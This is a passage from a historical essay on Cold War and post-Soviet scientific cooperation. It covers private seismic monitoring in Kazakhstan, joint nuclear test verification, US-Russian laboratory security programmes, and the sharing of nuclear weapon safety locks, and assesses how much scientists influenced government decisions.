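| 0.15 | About 230 kilotons |
| 0.30 | 150 kilotons |

American officials had known since the 1960s that they needed a correction. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 a government review panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests also needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet yields. With half the correction, the legal test in the example above would appear to exceed the limit by 80 kilotons.

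Estimates from a single P-wave measurement also had a random error of about a factor of two, so 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. That was misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. A government planning to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour. Combining estimates from independent kinds of seismic wave reduces the error. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, their combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6 and three give 1.5.

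The stations in Kazakhstan could help with the bias even though the Soviet Union switched them off during its own tests. Seismic waves lose the same amount of energy whichever way they travel between two places, so recordings of American tests in Nevada showed how much the rock at each end weakened the waves. Cochran reported that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

But seismologists had largely worked this out already. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University had concluded before the project began that the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, while others claimed 260 to 800 kilotons. The joint project served mainly as a public demonstration. Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that most of its findings were no surprise to specialists.

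### Washington's objections

The Reagan administration said that a moratorium could not be verified and that the Soviet Union had probably broken the existing limit. It also said that Moscow had stopped testing only after it had tested a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had to test warheads for its MX and Trident II missiles and an X-ray laser for missile defence. Seismometers could help with the first two objections but not with the others. Because the administration wanted to develop new weapons, it had a reason to refuse a ban even if verification was perfect.

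The Reagan administration's treatment of the Soviet seismologists supports the view that verification was not the main obstacle. When the NRDC invited them in September 1986 to choose sites around the Nevada test range, the administration said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring yields. They declined and instead spent seven days in California, where they chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples. The Nevada stations with Soviet equipment did not start operating until 1988.

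Congress was more receptive than the administration. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, after Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, had held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan in the chamber. The NRDC wrote that key moderates saw the project as a possible sign of a change in Soviet attitudes to verification. The project persuaded people who were already half convinced but not the more suspicious administration, which is roughly how Kydd expects a costly gesture to work. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure days before Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October, and American testing continued.

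Congress forced a halt to US nuclear testing in 1992, six years later. Von Hippel presents that law, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, as the eventual result of the opening in Kazakhstan. The project probably revived the campaign for a test ban. By 1992, however, the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had stopped testing, and these were much stronger reasons to stop than the seismic data.

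### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments made their own joint measurements in 1988, with one nuclear explosion at each test site. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to Nevada to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before the private agreement, so the idea did not come from the NRDC.

To use CORRTEX, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and technicians use the rate at which the cable shortens to work out the wave's speed and then the yield. Misjudging the distance between the cable and the bomb by one metre can change the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also can't find secret tests, because the hole has to be beside a bomb whose location is already known.

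Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was in the Nevada control room for the August 1988 test. He tells Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that his colleagues had picked a device close to the 150-kiloton limit, and that he feared either an embarrassingly large explosion or none at all. CORRTEX, the American method, measured a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, as the Americans had planned, and pointed out that the Americans were in apparent violation according to their own method. The State Department said the test had complied with the limit.

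The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kilotons by combining two kinds of seismic wave, using calibration curves that seismologists had derived before the experiment. Two explosions are too few to rank the methods, but they undercut the administration's claim that CORRTEX was plainly superior, which a congressional study had disputed earlier that year.

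In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty. The rules allowed on-site inspections and seismic stations in the testing country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. According to Phippen, the joint experiment made ratification possible by proving that the measuring methods worked.

Van der Vink and Paine think the delay had always been political, and that opponents of a complete ban promoted CORRTEX to stall. They quote an official who had just left Reagan's Defense Department and who said in 1988 that some people in the government regarded the method's limitations "as virtues". Paine worked for the NRDC and had campaigned for a ban, but the official had no such interest. The experiment probably did help ratification, by giving an administration that had called the treaty unverifiable a respectable way to change its mind. Ratification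 required little else of the administration, since the United States had been observing the limit since 1976.

### A warhead at sea

Velikhov and Cochran planned their next demonstration on a flight back from Nevada in 1988. The Soviet government wanted the coming treaty on long-range weapons, START, to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators answered that inspectors could not tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive checks.

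On 5 July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested radiation detectors on the Slava, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile in a launcher. Gorbachev had backed the experiment over the objections of Yuli Khariton, the senior Soviet bomb designer. The Americans placed a detector by the launcher and recorded gamma rays from the warhead. Soviet physicists flew past in a helicopter with a detector for the neutrons that plutonium gives off. One Soviet scientist had earlier told Velikhov that his instrument would work from a mile away. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that the helicopter team detected the warhead from as far as 70 metres away.

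A detector can find an unshielded warhead at short range when the owner cooperates. This helps inspectors check a particular launcher, but not count the warheads a navy has hidden elsewhere. Cochran said later that he "knew you couldn't verify" a limit on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles this way and had wanted the chance to do the measurements. START contained no verified limit on these missiles. In 1990 the two sides made a political promise to deploy no more than 880 each, and in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, both presidents ordered the missiles off their ships and submarines. There is no sign that the readings from the Slava affected either decision.

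### What reached Gorbachev

Most of the testimony about scientists' influence on Gorbachev comes from von Hippel, Cochran and Roald Sagdeev, who succeeded Velikhov as head of the Soviet scientists' committee. All three were Velikhov's friends and took part in the events, but their case for his influence is still good because Party documents support some of it. Velikhov had travelled to London with Gorbachev in December 1984, and the Central Committee named him to lead the seismic project.

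Velikhov's influence had limits. In February 1987 he proposed that Gorbachev open a laser site at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had described as an anti-satellite weapon. The Central Committee refused within five days, after staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. He got Americans into the site two years later, when relations were far better.

Von Hippel's influence is harder to establish. When he lectured Gorbachev on seismology in July 1986, Gorbachev was "reserved". Pravda reported the meeting on its front page the next day, and von Hippel guesses that Velikhov had wanted the meeting for the publicity.

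Stronger evidence that the scientists influenced Gorbachev comes from the KGB. On 11 February 1987 von Hippel and a colleague, Jeremy Stone, visited the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile. Stone and Sakharov agreed that Moscow should no longer insist on American limits to SDI as a condition for deep cuts in missiles. The KGB had bugged the flat, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript, on which someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages. Soon afterwards Gorbachev dropped the condition, which cleared the way for the INF Treaty. But the underlined passages were mostly facts about the balance of forces, and Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, sent Gorbachev a memorandum that same month urging him to separate the two issues. Velikhov and Sagdeev had also been saying this in private, so the American visitors may have strengthened the advice,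 but Gorbachev would have heard it without them.

Soviet analysts' ideas could also reach Gorbachev through foreign scientists. That February Andrei Kokoshin, one of several Soviet analysts who favoured purely defensive armies, rode with von Hippel to a meeting in the Kremlin. He urged von Hippel to say more about the subject in his speech to Gorbachev, and they drafted a couple of sentences together. In October von Hippel and three West European specialists wrote to Gorbachev proposing equal, lower numbers of tanks and aircraft in Europe. Gorbachev answered that this was "very close to our understanding of the problem". Von Hippel points out that the 1990 treaty on conventional forces took much the same approach. Kokoshin may have been using respected foreigners to support a view he already held. If so, the letter shows how a Soviet adviser won an argument at home.

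Supporters of Pugwash report that Gorbachev credited its scientists with influencing him. Even if he did, a general tribute would be weak evidence, because it doesn't connect a meeting to a decision and he had political reasons to flatter Western scientists. Velikhov's background is better evidence. According to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), he had taken part in discussions connected with Pugwash and with Doty's study group, where he talked about deep cuts in nuclear arsenals with the American physicist Richard Garwin. Gorbachev therefore had an adviser who knew the American arguments and the people who made them. Von Hippel also says that Gorbachev regarded the West's mass movements against nuclear weapons as allies. Their influence did not depend on scientists meeting in private.

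### What came before the thaw

| Date | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| November 1983 | American scientists visit Velikhov's committee | Soviet negotiators leave the missile talks |
| March to August 1985 | | Gorbachev takes power and halts nuclear tests |
| October 1985 | Velikhov suggests private monitoring | |
| November 1985 | | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
| May to July 1986 | The NRDC and the Academy sign their agreement and set up the first station | The Central Committee approves the project |
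| October 1986 | | The Reykjavik summit ends without agreement |
| February 1987 | Soviet officers begin to shut the stations down during tests | Soviet tests resume |
| December 1987 | | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |
| August to September 1988 | | The governments hold the Joint Verification Experiment |
| July 1989 | American and Soviet scientists measure a warhead on the Slava | |

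The seismic project did not begin before political relations started to improve. The first station opened eight months after the Geneva summit. Velikhov made his suggestion a month before the summit, but he was responding to Gorbachev's halt in testing, which had already eased a hostile measure. The talks of 1983 and 1984 did come before the thaw, and they mattered because Velikhov learned from them whom to ask. However, they are an example of early safety cooperation only if exchanging arguments counts as safety cooperation.

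Soviet leaders had accepted foreign seismic equipment in principle in 1962, when they agreed to "black boxes." In 1979, during negotiations on a complete test ban, the Soviet Union agreed to an American station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The United States withdrew its offer of the station after the invasion of Afghanistan because it would no longer export the instruments. Gorbachev went further by admitting foreigners near the main Soviet test site while the United States was still testing and had promised nothing in return. That access depended on a leader willing to overrule his military, a condition scientists could not create.

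The project passes the transmission test on the Soviet side, where a private proposal became a Central Committee decision in six weeks, and in the House of Representatives, where it helped produce the vote, but it fails in the White House. It also passes a narrow version of the counterfactual test, because the site would probably have stayed closed in 1986 without the NRDC. The American government would not take part, the legislators could not, and Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing. There is less reason to credit the project with the wider thaw. Reagan and Gorbachev had begun meeting before the first seismometer arrived, and the INF Treaty dealt with missiles, which seismometers could not count, so the two leaders would very probably have signed it without the project.

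## Programme records of weapons laboratories working together after 1991

American and Soviet weapons scientists kept talking after measuring each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. At the Nevada test, the Soviet physicist Vadim Simonenko suggested to Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, that the two sides use underground explosions for joint science. Four years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, their laboratories began working together and continued for about two decades. The programme left budgets, contracts and lists of upgraded buildings, so its results are easier to measure than those of a conference. But most of its history also comes from people who took part.

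### Contacts before the collapse

Some of the contacts began before the thaw of 1985. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16, the secret city (now Sarov) where Soviet scientists designed their first atomic bomb, both used explosives to compress magnetic fields to enormous strengths. They met at a Siberian conference in 1982, when relations were poor, and their contact had nothing to do with safety. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of American participants published in Los Alamos Science, Fowler recalls that they became friends while "each of us was trying to get information from the other". One of Pavlovskii's generators so impressed the US Air Force that it had Los Alamos copy it, at a cost of almost $300,000.

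From 1989 the Soviet scientists made most of the offers to work together. In October 1990 Viktor Mikhailov, a senior weapons scientist who later became Russia's atomic energy minister, invited American negotiators to Arzamas-16, where no American had been before. Hecker says his side was slower because it suspected the Soviet scientists of wanting intelligence. Los Alamos drew up a plan for cooperation that December, but the White House was busy with the Gulf War and did not respond for about nine months.

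Joseph Pilat, another member of the round table, thinks Soviet scientists in these years were still working within or at the edges of a narrow official agenda. Mikhailov's invitation supports this view, since he had to discuss it twice with Gorbachev's deputy. Alla Kassianova, a Stanford researcher writing for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, also concludes that scientists could not have started such work without government authorisation.

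The American government changed its mind in December 1991. The energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his laboratory directors how to keep Soviet bomb designers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran and Iraq. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Soviet laboratories, and Watkins told him to go ahead. In February 1992 the directors of Arzamas-16 and the other Russian design laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American directors returned the visit the same month. A scientist's suggestion led directly to the government's decision, though President Bush was already worried about a "brain drain" and Congress had already authorised $400 million to help secure the Soviet arsenal.

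### Why science came first

At Chelyabinsk-70, the directors drafted a list of joint topics that ranged from physics experiments to the control of nuclear materials and the safety of weapons. Watkins approved the physics almost immediately, but several government agencies had to review everything else. Cooperation began with physics partly because it was the only subject on the list that Watkins could approve alone.

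The Russians were not ready to discuss nuclear materials either. When Hecker asked in 1992 how they would check within a few hours that all their plutonium was there, nobody answered. American specialists later learned that the Russian plants kept huge paper records that nobody checked. Managers also set spare plutonium aside in case they fell short of a production target, and sometimes lost track of it. Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, did not admit until June 1994 that he might not detect a theft by his own staff.

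Physics was a more comfortable subject because the Russians could work on it as equals. Pavlovskii told the Americans that his colleagues did not want welfare. They also expected working with Los Alamos to raise their standing with their own government.

The laboratories signed their first contracts in October 1992. Los Alamos paid $100,000 to test a Russian generator at Arzamas-16 and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, a third of what it had spent to copy one. The first joint experiment took place at Arzamas-16 in September 1993. The next month, Russian scientists came to Los Alamos to help measure how strong a magnetic field a superconductor could withstand.

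A month before the first experiment, Belugin complained privately to Steve Younger of Los Alamos that his staff were not being paid regularly and that no American money had arrived. He warned that America was driving them into the hands of the Chinese. Younger told Senator Pete Domenici, who repeated the warning in the Senate while asking for money for Russian weapons scientists, and Congress provided $35 million. An aide to Domenici was already designing such a programme, so Belugin probably helped win support for an existing idea.

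Hecker and Younger believe that the physics experiments built the trust that made security work possible. In the spring of 1994 Younger called Radi Ilkaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, to propose joint work on guarding and counting nuclear material, and Moscow agreed within a weekend. But engineers from the same two laboratories had already spent nearly two years discussing such a system in official talks about a storage building. Those talks supplied much of the technical plan, and the experiments had made each side confident that the other would deliver. Cooperation spread from an easy subject to a hard one, much as Mitrany had hoped, but this happened after the two governments had stopped being enemies.

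### What the programmes produced

Matthew Bunn's chapter in Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021) gives the fullest account of the security work. Bunn worked on these programmes in the White House. The table combines his figures with figures from the Los Alamos round table and from CISAC, the Stanford centre that Hecker later joined.

| Strand | Money | Scale and results |
|---|---|---|
| Science | $200,000 in the first contracts; about $550,000 from Los Alamos in 1996 | More than 400 joint papers and presentations on the physics of matter at extreme pressures and temperatures, 1993 to 2013 |
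| Security of nuclear material | $2 million in 1994; over $100 million in 1997 | One Russian institute in 1994 and eight by 1996; later most buildings that held bomb material |
| Safety of warheads | No total published | Three laboratories on each side; more than 100 joint projects by 2005 |
| Conversion to civilian work | $35 million for industrial partnerships in 1994, none in 1995; about $84 million through an international science centre by 1996 | Paid civilian research, but few signs of lasting conversion |

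According to CISAC's *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, American and Russian metallurgists had disagreed for forty years about how to keep plutonium stable, and joint work that began in 1998 showed that the Russians had been right on a central point. This work was scientifically valuable, but under the definitions used here it was general scientific exchange.

The security work dealt with more urgent problems. Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, behind a fence overgrown with weeds. By December 1994 the building had a modern system for guarding and counting the uranium, which the two sides showed to other Russian institutes. The Russian navy then asked for help with its reactor fuel.

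In September 1998 Byron Gardner, of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, met a Russian admiral in a Moscow bar and proposed, without authorisation, that they also secure the navy's warheads. The admiral considered the subject too sensitive for email, so they agreed that he would reply with only "da" or "nyet". He wrote "da", Washington approved, and the other nuclear branches of the Russian military later joined. Official talks on upgrading warhead stores had nearly stalled, so the relationship between the two men very probably led both governments to act sooner.

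Work on warhead safety began with a Russian request. In an interview published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Ilkaev recalls that after the Chernobyl accident most Russian weapons specialists wanted technical devices to reduce the danger of human error. They looked for subjects they could learn about from the Americans without revealing secrets. The laboratories held four symposia in 1993 and 1994, and a formal agreement, the Weapons Safety and Security Exchange, took effect in June 1995. In CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, Hecker and his colleague Paul White report that, according to a Russian expert, Russia adopted new federal rules on weapons safety because of these exchanges.

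Conversion to civilian work achieved the least. Younger's *Russian-American Collaboration* (1993) described early signs of malnutrition in the closed cities and estimated that perhaps a few thousand people knew enough about nuclear weapons to be dangerous elsewhere. Paying them to do civilian research gave them a reason to stay. Belugin at first thought the international science centre was nearly worthless because he wanted to work directly with Los Alamos. But by 1996 the two Russian laboratories were receiving perhaps a quarter to a third of the centre's money. Hecker said that year he did not think the programme had converted the scientists, and that converting them had never been a realistic goal.

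### Direct contracts and government programmes

The laboratories' contracts were small compared with Cooperative Threat Reduction, a Defense Department programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had begun in 1991. The programme helped to destroy missiles and silos and to move warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to Russia, which scientists could not have done under research contracts. By 1996 it had spent over $1 billion, nearly all on American goods and services.

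Threat Reduction made much slower progress on securing nuclear material. American officials wanted to buy only American equipment and to inspect the sites, and Russian officials would not admit in formal talks that they had a problem. In 1993 the two governments settled on a demonstration at two sites that held only low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb.

The laboratories and the governments worked on the same problem in the same country at the same time, so comparing them is unusually informative. Official talks began in 1992, but by early 1994 they had not led to upgrades at any building that held bomb material. The laboratories signed their first security contracts in June 1994 and had a working system six months later. They bought Russian equipment where they could and accepted photographs as proof of work at the most sensitive sites.

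The comparison is still imperfect because the official talks also sped up in 1994. A worker at one Russian plant had stolen 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in 1992, and further thefts and seizures in 1993 and 1994 alarmed both governments. Bunn suggests that the talks sped up because of this alarm, American offers of reciprocal visits or the laboratories' example. The direct contracts probably brought the first upgrades forward, but both governments might soon have found another way to begin.

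In 1997 the US Energy Department merged the two efforts and put its own officials in charge. They wrote new security standards without consulting the Russians and refused to pay for work that Americans could not inspect in person. Upgrades had begun at Russia's warhead assembly plants on the understanding that no American would visit, but that work stopped and never resumed. Bunn calls this a betrayal of Russian experts who had vouched for the Americans to their country's security services.

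There were reasons for tighter central management. At one Russian site, experts from three American laboratories had recommended four different computer systems for counting the same material. Central managers could also direct money to the most dangerous sites first. But central management was slow when the two governments disagreed about access. In 1997 and 1998 the governments agreed on quick improvements at 123 places where Russia kept warheads, but much of the equipment was still in warehouses years later.

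The work sped up most when the two presidents intervened. Bunn and a colleague calculated in 2004 that the upgrades would take another thirteen years at the current pace. Early the next year, American officials showed the Russian defence minister satellite photographs of weaknesses at warhead stores, such as trees that had fallen across fences. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin then set a deadline of the end of 2008, which their officials largely met for the sites on the agreed list. Scientists had shown earlier that the work was possible, but they did not have the authority to order it everywhere.

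### Did cooperation avert a disaster?

In the epilogue to *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), the participants' history, Hecker writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. He says there were no serious accidents, nobody stole or sold a weapon, and little material or expertise leaked out. He calls cooperation between the laboratories critical to that result.

Reviewers of the book largely agree. Bunn wrote in Physics Today that the scientists had worked together "to save the world", which he said was only a slight overstatement. Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, judged more cautiously that the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be significantly higher without the cooperation. But neither is an outside judge, because Bunn had helped to run the government's side and Roth worked at the Harvard project that Bunn leads.

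Hecker's remarks from 1996 suggest another explanation for the good outcome. He said he had always thought the danger of losing scientists to Iraq or Iran was small, because they were patriots who had grown up in closed towns and were unlikely to leave. He also found the double fences around Arzamas-16 impressive. Pilat thought people had exaggerated both the brain drain and the danger of theft. If they were right, Russian workers and guards would have prevented most of the feared disasters anyway.

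The early record partly supports this view. Another article in Los Alamos Science (1996) reported that nobody had yet stolen enough material for a weapon, though most buildings still lacked modern controls. But during the financial crisis of 1998, some sites lost the electricity for their alarms, and guards left their posts to look for food in the forest. The commander responsible for Russia's warheads later said that terrorists had scouted the storage sites, and a court case in 2003 revealed that a Russian businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium.

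Nobody can say how many thefts the new locks and detectors prevented, because thieves who were deterred left no record. The upgrades very probably made theft harder, and American emergency aid, such as generators and winter uniforms for guards, helped some sites through the crisis, which is a substantial achievement. But Hecker's list of things that did not go wrong cannot establish that cooperation averted a catastrophe, because it cannot show that one would otherwise have happened.

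### Refusals and unkept promises

In March 1996 President Clinton directed the American laboratories to work with their Russian counterparts on the science of keeping weapons reliable without testing them. He hoped this would help persuade Russia to accept and observe a complete test ban. Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who had led joint fusion research with Arzamas-16, reported in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy* (2012) that the work had declined so far that there were fewer joint activities related to the ban than when Clinton issued the order.

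Lindemuth blames the US government for much of this. He argues that it turned down Russian proposals and broke promises to expand the work, and that this may have made Russia more reluctant to cooperate in larger programmes. For example, a series of five successful workshops on computing ended after 1997 because an American official would no longer let his office fund them, and the Russians did not understand why.

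Lindemuth also feared that the neglect might contribute to a Russian return to nuclear testing. He had lost a project he cared about, and a decision to resume testing would depend on much larger military questions. His account of the broken promises is more convincing because it fits what Bunn says about the Energy Department's change of rules in 1997. In both cases, Russian scientists had persuaded suspicious officials at home that the Americans were reliable, and the American government then made them look naive.

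### How the agreements ended

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The warhead safety agreement expires |
| June 2013 | The 1992 framework for Cooperative Threat Reduction in Russia expires |
| 2014 | Washington halts nuclear energy cooperation; Moscow suspends nearly all nuclear security work |
| 2016 | Moscow suspends agreements on plutonium disposal and nuclear research |

Accounts differ on who ended the warhead safety agreement. Kassianova writes that Russia chose not to extend it. Hecker and White blame both governments, because the United States had added legal restrictions and begun using the exchanges to pursue arms control, while Russia was increasingly unwilling to admit American technicians. Bunn points to an American demand that Russia pay for any damage, even if an American had caused it by sabotage.

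The security work on nuclear material continued, but Russia needed it less each year because its economy had recovered and the most urgent upgrades were finished. Russian officials had accepted visits to secret sites partly because money came with them, and they called visits without money "nuclear tourism". In 2012 Russia said it would not renew the 1992 framework. The two governments moved the remaining work under another agreement, but Russia showed little interest in signing new contracts. In late 2013 the PIR Center, a Moscow institute that had been one of the programme's strongest supporters, declared that American assistance had achieved its aims and must end.

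The programme was already near its end when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The United States then stopped joint work on nuclear energy, which Russia valued, and later that year Russia stopped the security work that the United States valued. Hecker complains that each government treated the work the other wanted as a favour it could withdraw. The two countries' regulators and a few institutes outside the Russian state nuclear corporation stayed in contact. Russia and the United States also continued to return Russian-made, weapons-usable fuel to Russia from reactors in other countries.

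### The exchange with China

Los Alamos tried to repeat its Russian success in China. By 1996 John Shaner, who had helped start the Russian programme, was responsible for developing one with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He told the round table that he first wanted a small group of scientists to build technical respect and trust there, so that they could act when an opportunity came, as in Russia. He added that it was harder to be sure where China was headed.

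This groundwork was under way in the year China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, before Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington in October 1997. Its timing therefore makes it a better example of scientists acting before political relations improved than the Russian programme was. But making contacts is only preparation for safety cooperation, and there is no sign that these contacts influenced the decision to hold the 1997 summit.

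In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear weapons designs, and the exchange stopped amid these allegations. The accusation was especially damaging to a programme that brought weapons designers together. But it is hard to say how much the Cox Report mattered by itself, because relations were already in crisis that month after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

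The Russian programme outlasted the Chinese one by about fifteen years, although many Americans suspected Russian scientists of spying too. The difference probably had more to do with what each government stood to lose than with trust among scientists. Russian laboratories needed the money, and American politicians feared that someone would steal Russian plutonium. China's nuclear complex had not collapsed, so few people in either capital had an urgent reason to defend the exchange.

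### How far the trust carried

The Russian programme fails the order test for the thaw that ended the Cold War, because its founders met in government negotiations about two years after the first Reagan-Gorbachev summit and started joint work only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It does well on transmission, since one can trace Hecker's and Gardner's proposals to decisions in both capitals. It passes the counterfactual test for particular decisions, especially the first upgrades and the opening of the navy's warhead stores.

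Trust among the scientists could also survive worsening political relations. In 1998 Hecker visited the abandoned Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and found scavengers digging for scrap metal near plutonium left over from experiments. He asked the Russian laboratories for help, though some of the material might reveal how Soviet weapons worked. Colleagues who already knew him agreed to discuss it and obtained permission. Years later they disclosed about 100 kilograms more plutonium, in even more sensitive forms. Russians, Americans and Kazakhs finished securing the site in 2012, four years after Russia's war with Georgia had badly damaged relations with Washington. The project also had the support of the three countries' presidents, who in 2010 had set the 2012 deadline.

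Cooperation depended on more than relations between the two governments. Barack Obama took office in 2009 promising to "reset" relations with Russia, and the presidents set up a joint group on nuclear energy and security. But Bunn reports that work at Russian sites slowed in the same years because Moscow no longer needed the help.

There is little evidence that the laboratories' cooperation slowed the wider deterioration in relations. Nobody has traced a milder Russian or American decision in 2008 or 2014 to the scientists' advice. The programme may have caused some resentment, since many Russians who had not taken part thought it had presented their country as too weak to look after its own weapons. Few people remembered that Russian experts had also visited nearly all the major American weapons sites.

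After 2014 the scientists could not protect even their own contacts, because both governments refused to let them meet. Hecker had planned *Doomed to Cooperate* as a single book in two languages, edited with Ilkaev and the former director of Chelyabinsk-70. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, his co-editors told him in early 2015 that the political crisis made this impossible and suggested separate American and Russian editions. Hecker wrote in 2016 that the goodwill was still there and that scientists on both sides were ready to resume cooperation. In 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, *Working with the Adversary*, from the American research organisation CNA, described the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with both Russia and China as "dim" and advised officials to prepare for the few opportunities that might arise.

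## Case records of rivals sharing safety devices and accident reports

American and Russian weapons laboratories began joint work on warhead safety only after the Soviet Union dissolved. But during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks on American weapons, and the two governments set up a warning system for nuclear accidents and agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding. Officials, naval officers and engineers did most of this work, so these cases show how much rivals can cooperate on safety with little or no help from contacts between scientists.

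### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from exploding unless someone enters the right code. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) says it guards against enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies. Allies were the original worry, because by 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in NATO countries. That year, a congressional committee asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into such locks, according to a document held by the National Security Archive. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make what another Archive page calls "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

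In June 1962 Kennedy decided to buy the locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), cites a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. American scientists had therefore persuaded their own government to fit the locks before anyone told the Soviet Union about them.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts how American officials used a public speech to tell Soviet leaders about the locks. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, gave the speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan in December 1962. The officials wanted Soviet leaders to know that American weapons were under firm control, and hoped the Soviets would fit similar locks to their own. McNaughton explained what the locks were for but gave away no designs.

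That was safe because a good lock stays secure even if others know it exists, as long as its code is secret. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who tries one every minute will open it within a week. If the lock shuts down after five wrong guesses, the thief's chance falls to one in 2,000. Soviet engineers who heard this could build such a lock, but the knowledge would not help them open an American one.

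McNaughton's speech came two months after the Cuban missile crisis and six months before the hotline agreement, so this sharing began before the thaw of 1963. But the United States made the disclosure in public, and the Soviet Union did not have to respond. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own weapons. It is unclear whether the speech hastened this, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep generals from firing weapons without permission.

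### Ding's argument about complexity

The United States shared safety technology with some nuclear states and refused others. Ding argues that its decisions depended on how complex the technology was. If a device is simple, a rival needs only the idea and can build the device itself. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone who has it. Specialists from the two countries then have to spend a long time together, and they may reveal how their weapons work. Ding argues that governments will accept this risk only where the specialists have come to trust each other.

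Modern permissive action links (PALs) are complex locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Engineers bury them deep in the weapon so that nobody can bypass them, which makes it hard to explain a PAL without explaining the warhead around it.

| Case | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple locks | Shared the idea in public |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex safety and security methods | Shared them through the laboratories |
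| China, 1990s | Complex locks | Refused |
| Pakistan, early 2000s | Complex locks | Refused |

Mistrust on either side can stop a transfer of safety devices. The Clinton administration feared that helping China with PALs would reveal too much about American warheads. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered giving PALs to Pakistan but decided that it could not, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The newspaper also reported that Pakistani officials suspected American PALs might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons.

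Specialists can help with a complex device while revealing less. The political scientist Richard Ullman reported in 1989 that American specialists had assisted France, an ally, through "negative guidance" in the 1970s. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the right track. The French still learned a good deal this way, and American officials might not have risked it with an enemy.

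Ding's four cases fit his theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that politics determined what the United States shared. Russia was the only country to receive complex help, and by then it was poor and friendly and had a lot of badly guarded plutonium. American officials trusted China and Pakistan less and had less urgent reasons to help them. American and Chinese weapons scientists were also meeting in the 1990s, but these contacts were not enough to win approval for sharing the locks. Separating the effects of complexity and politics would require a case in which a government shared something complex with a rival it still regarded as hostile, or refused to share something simple.

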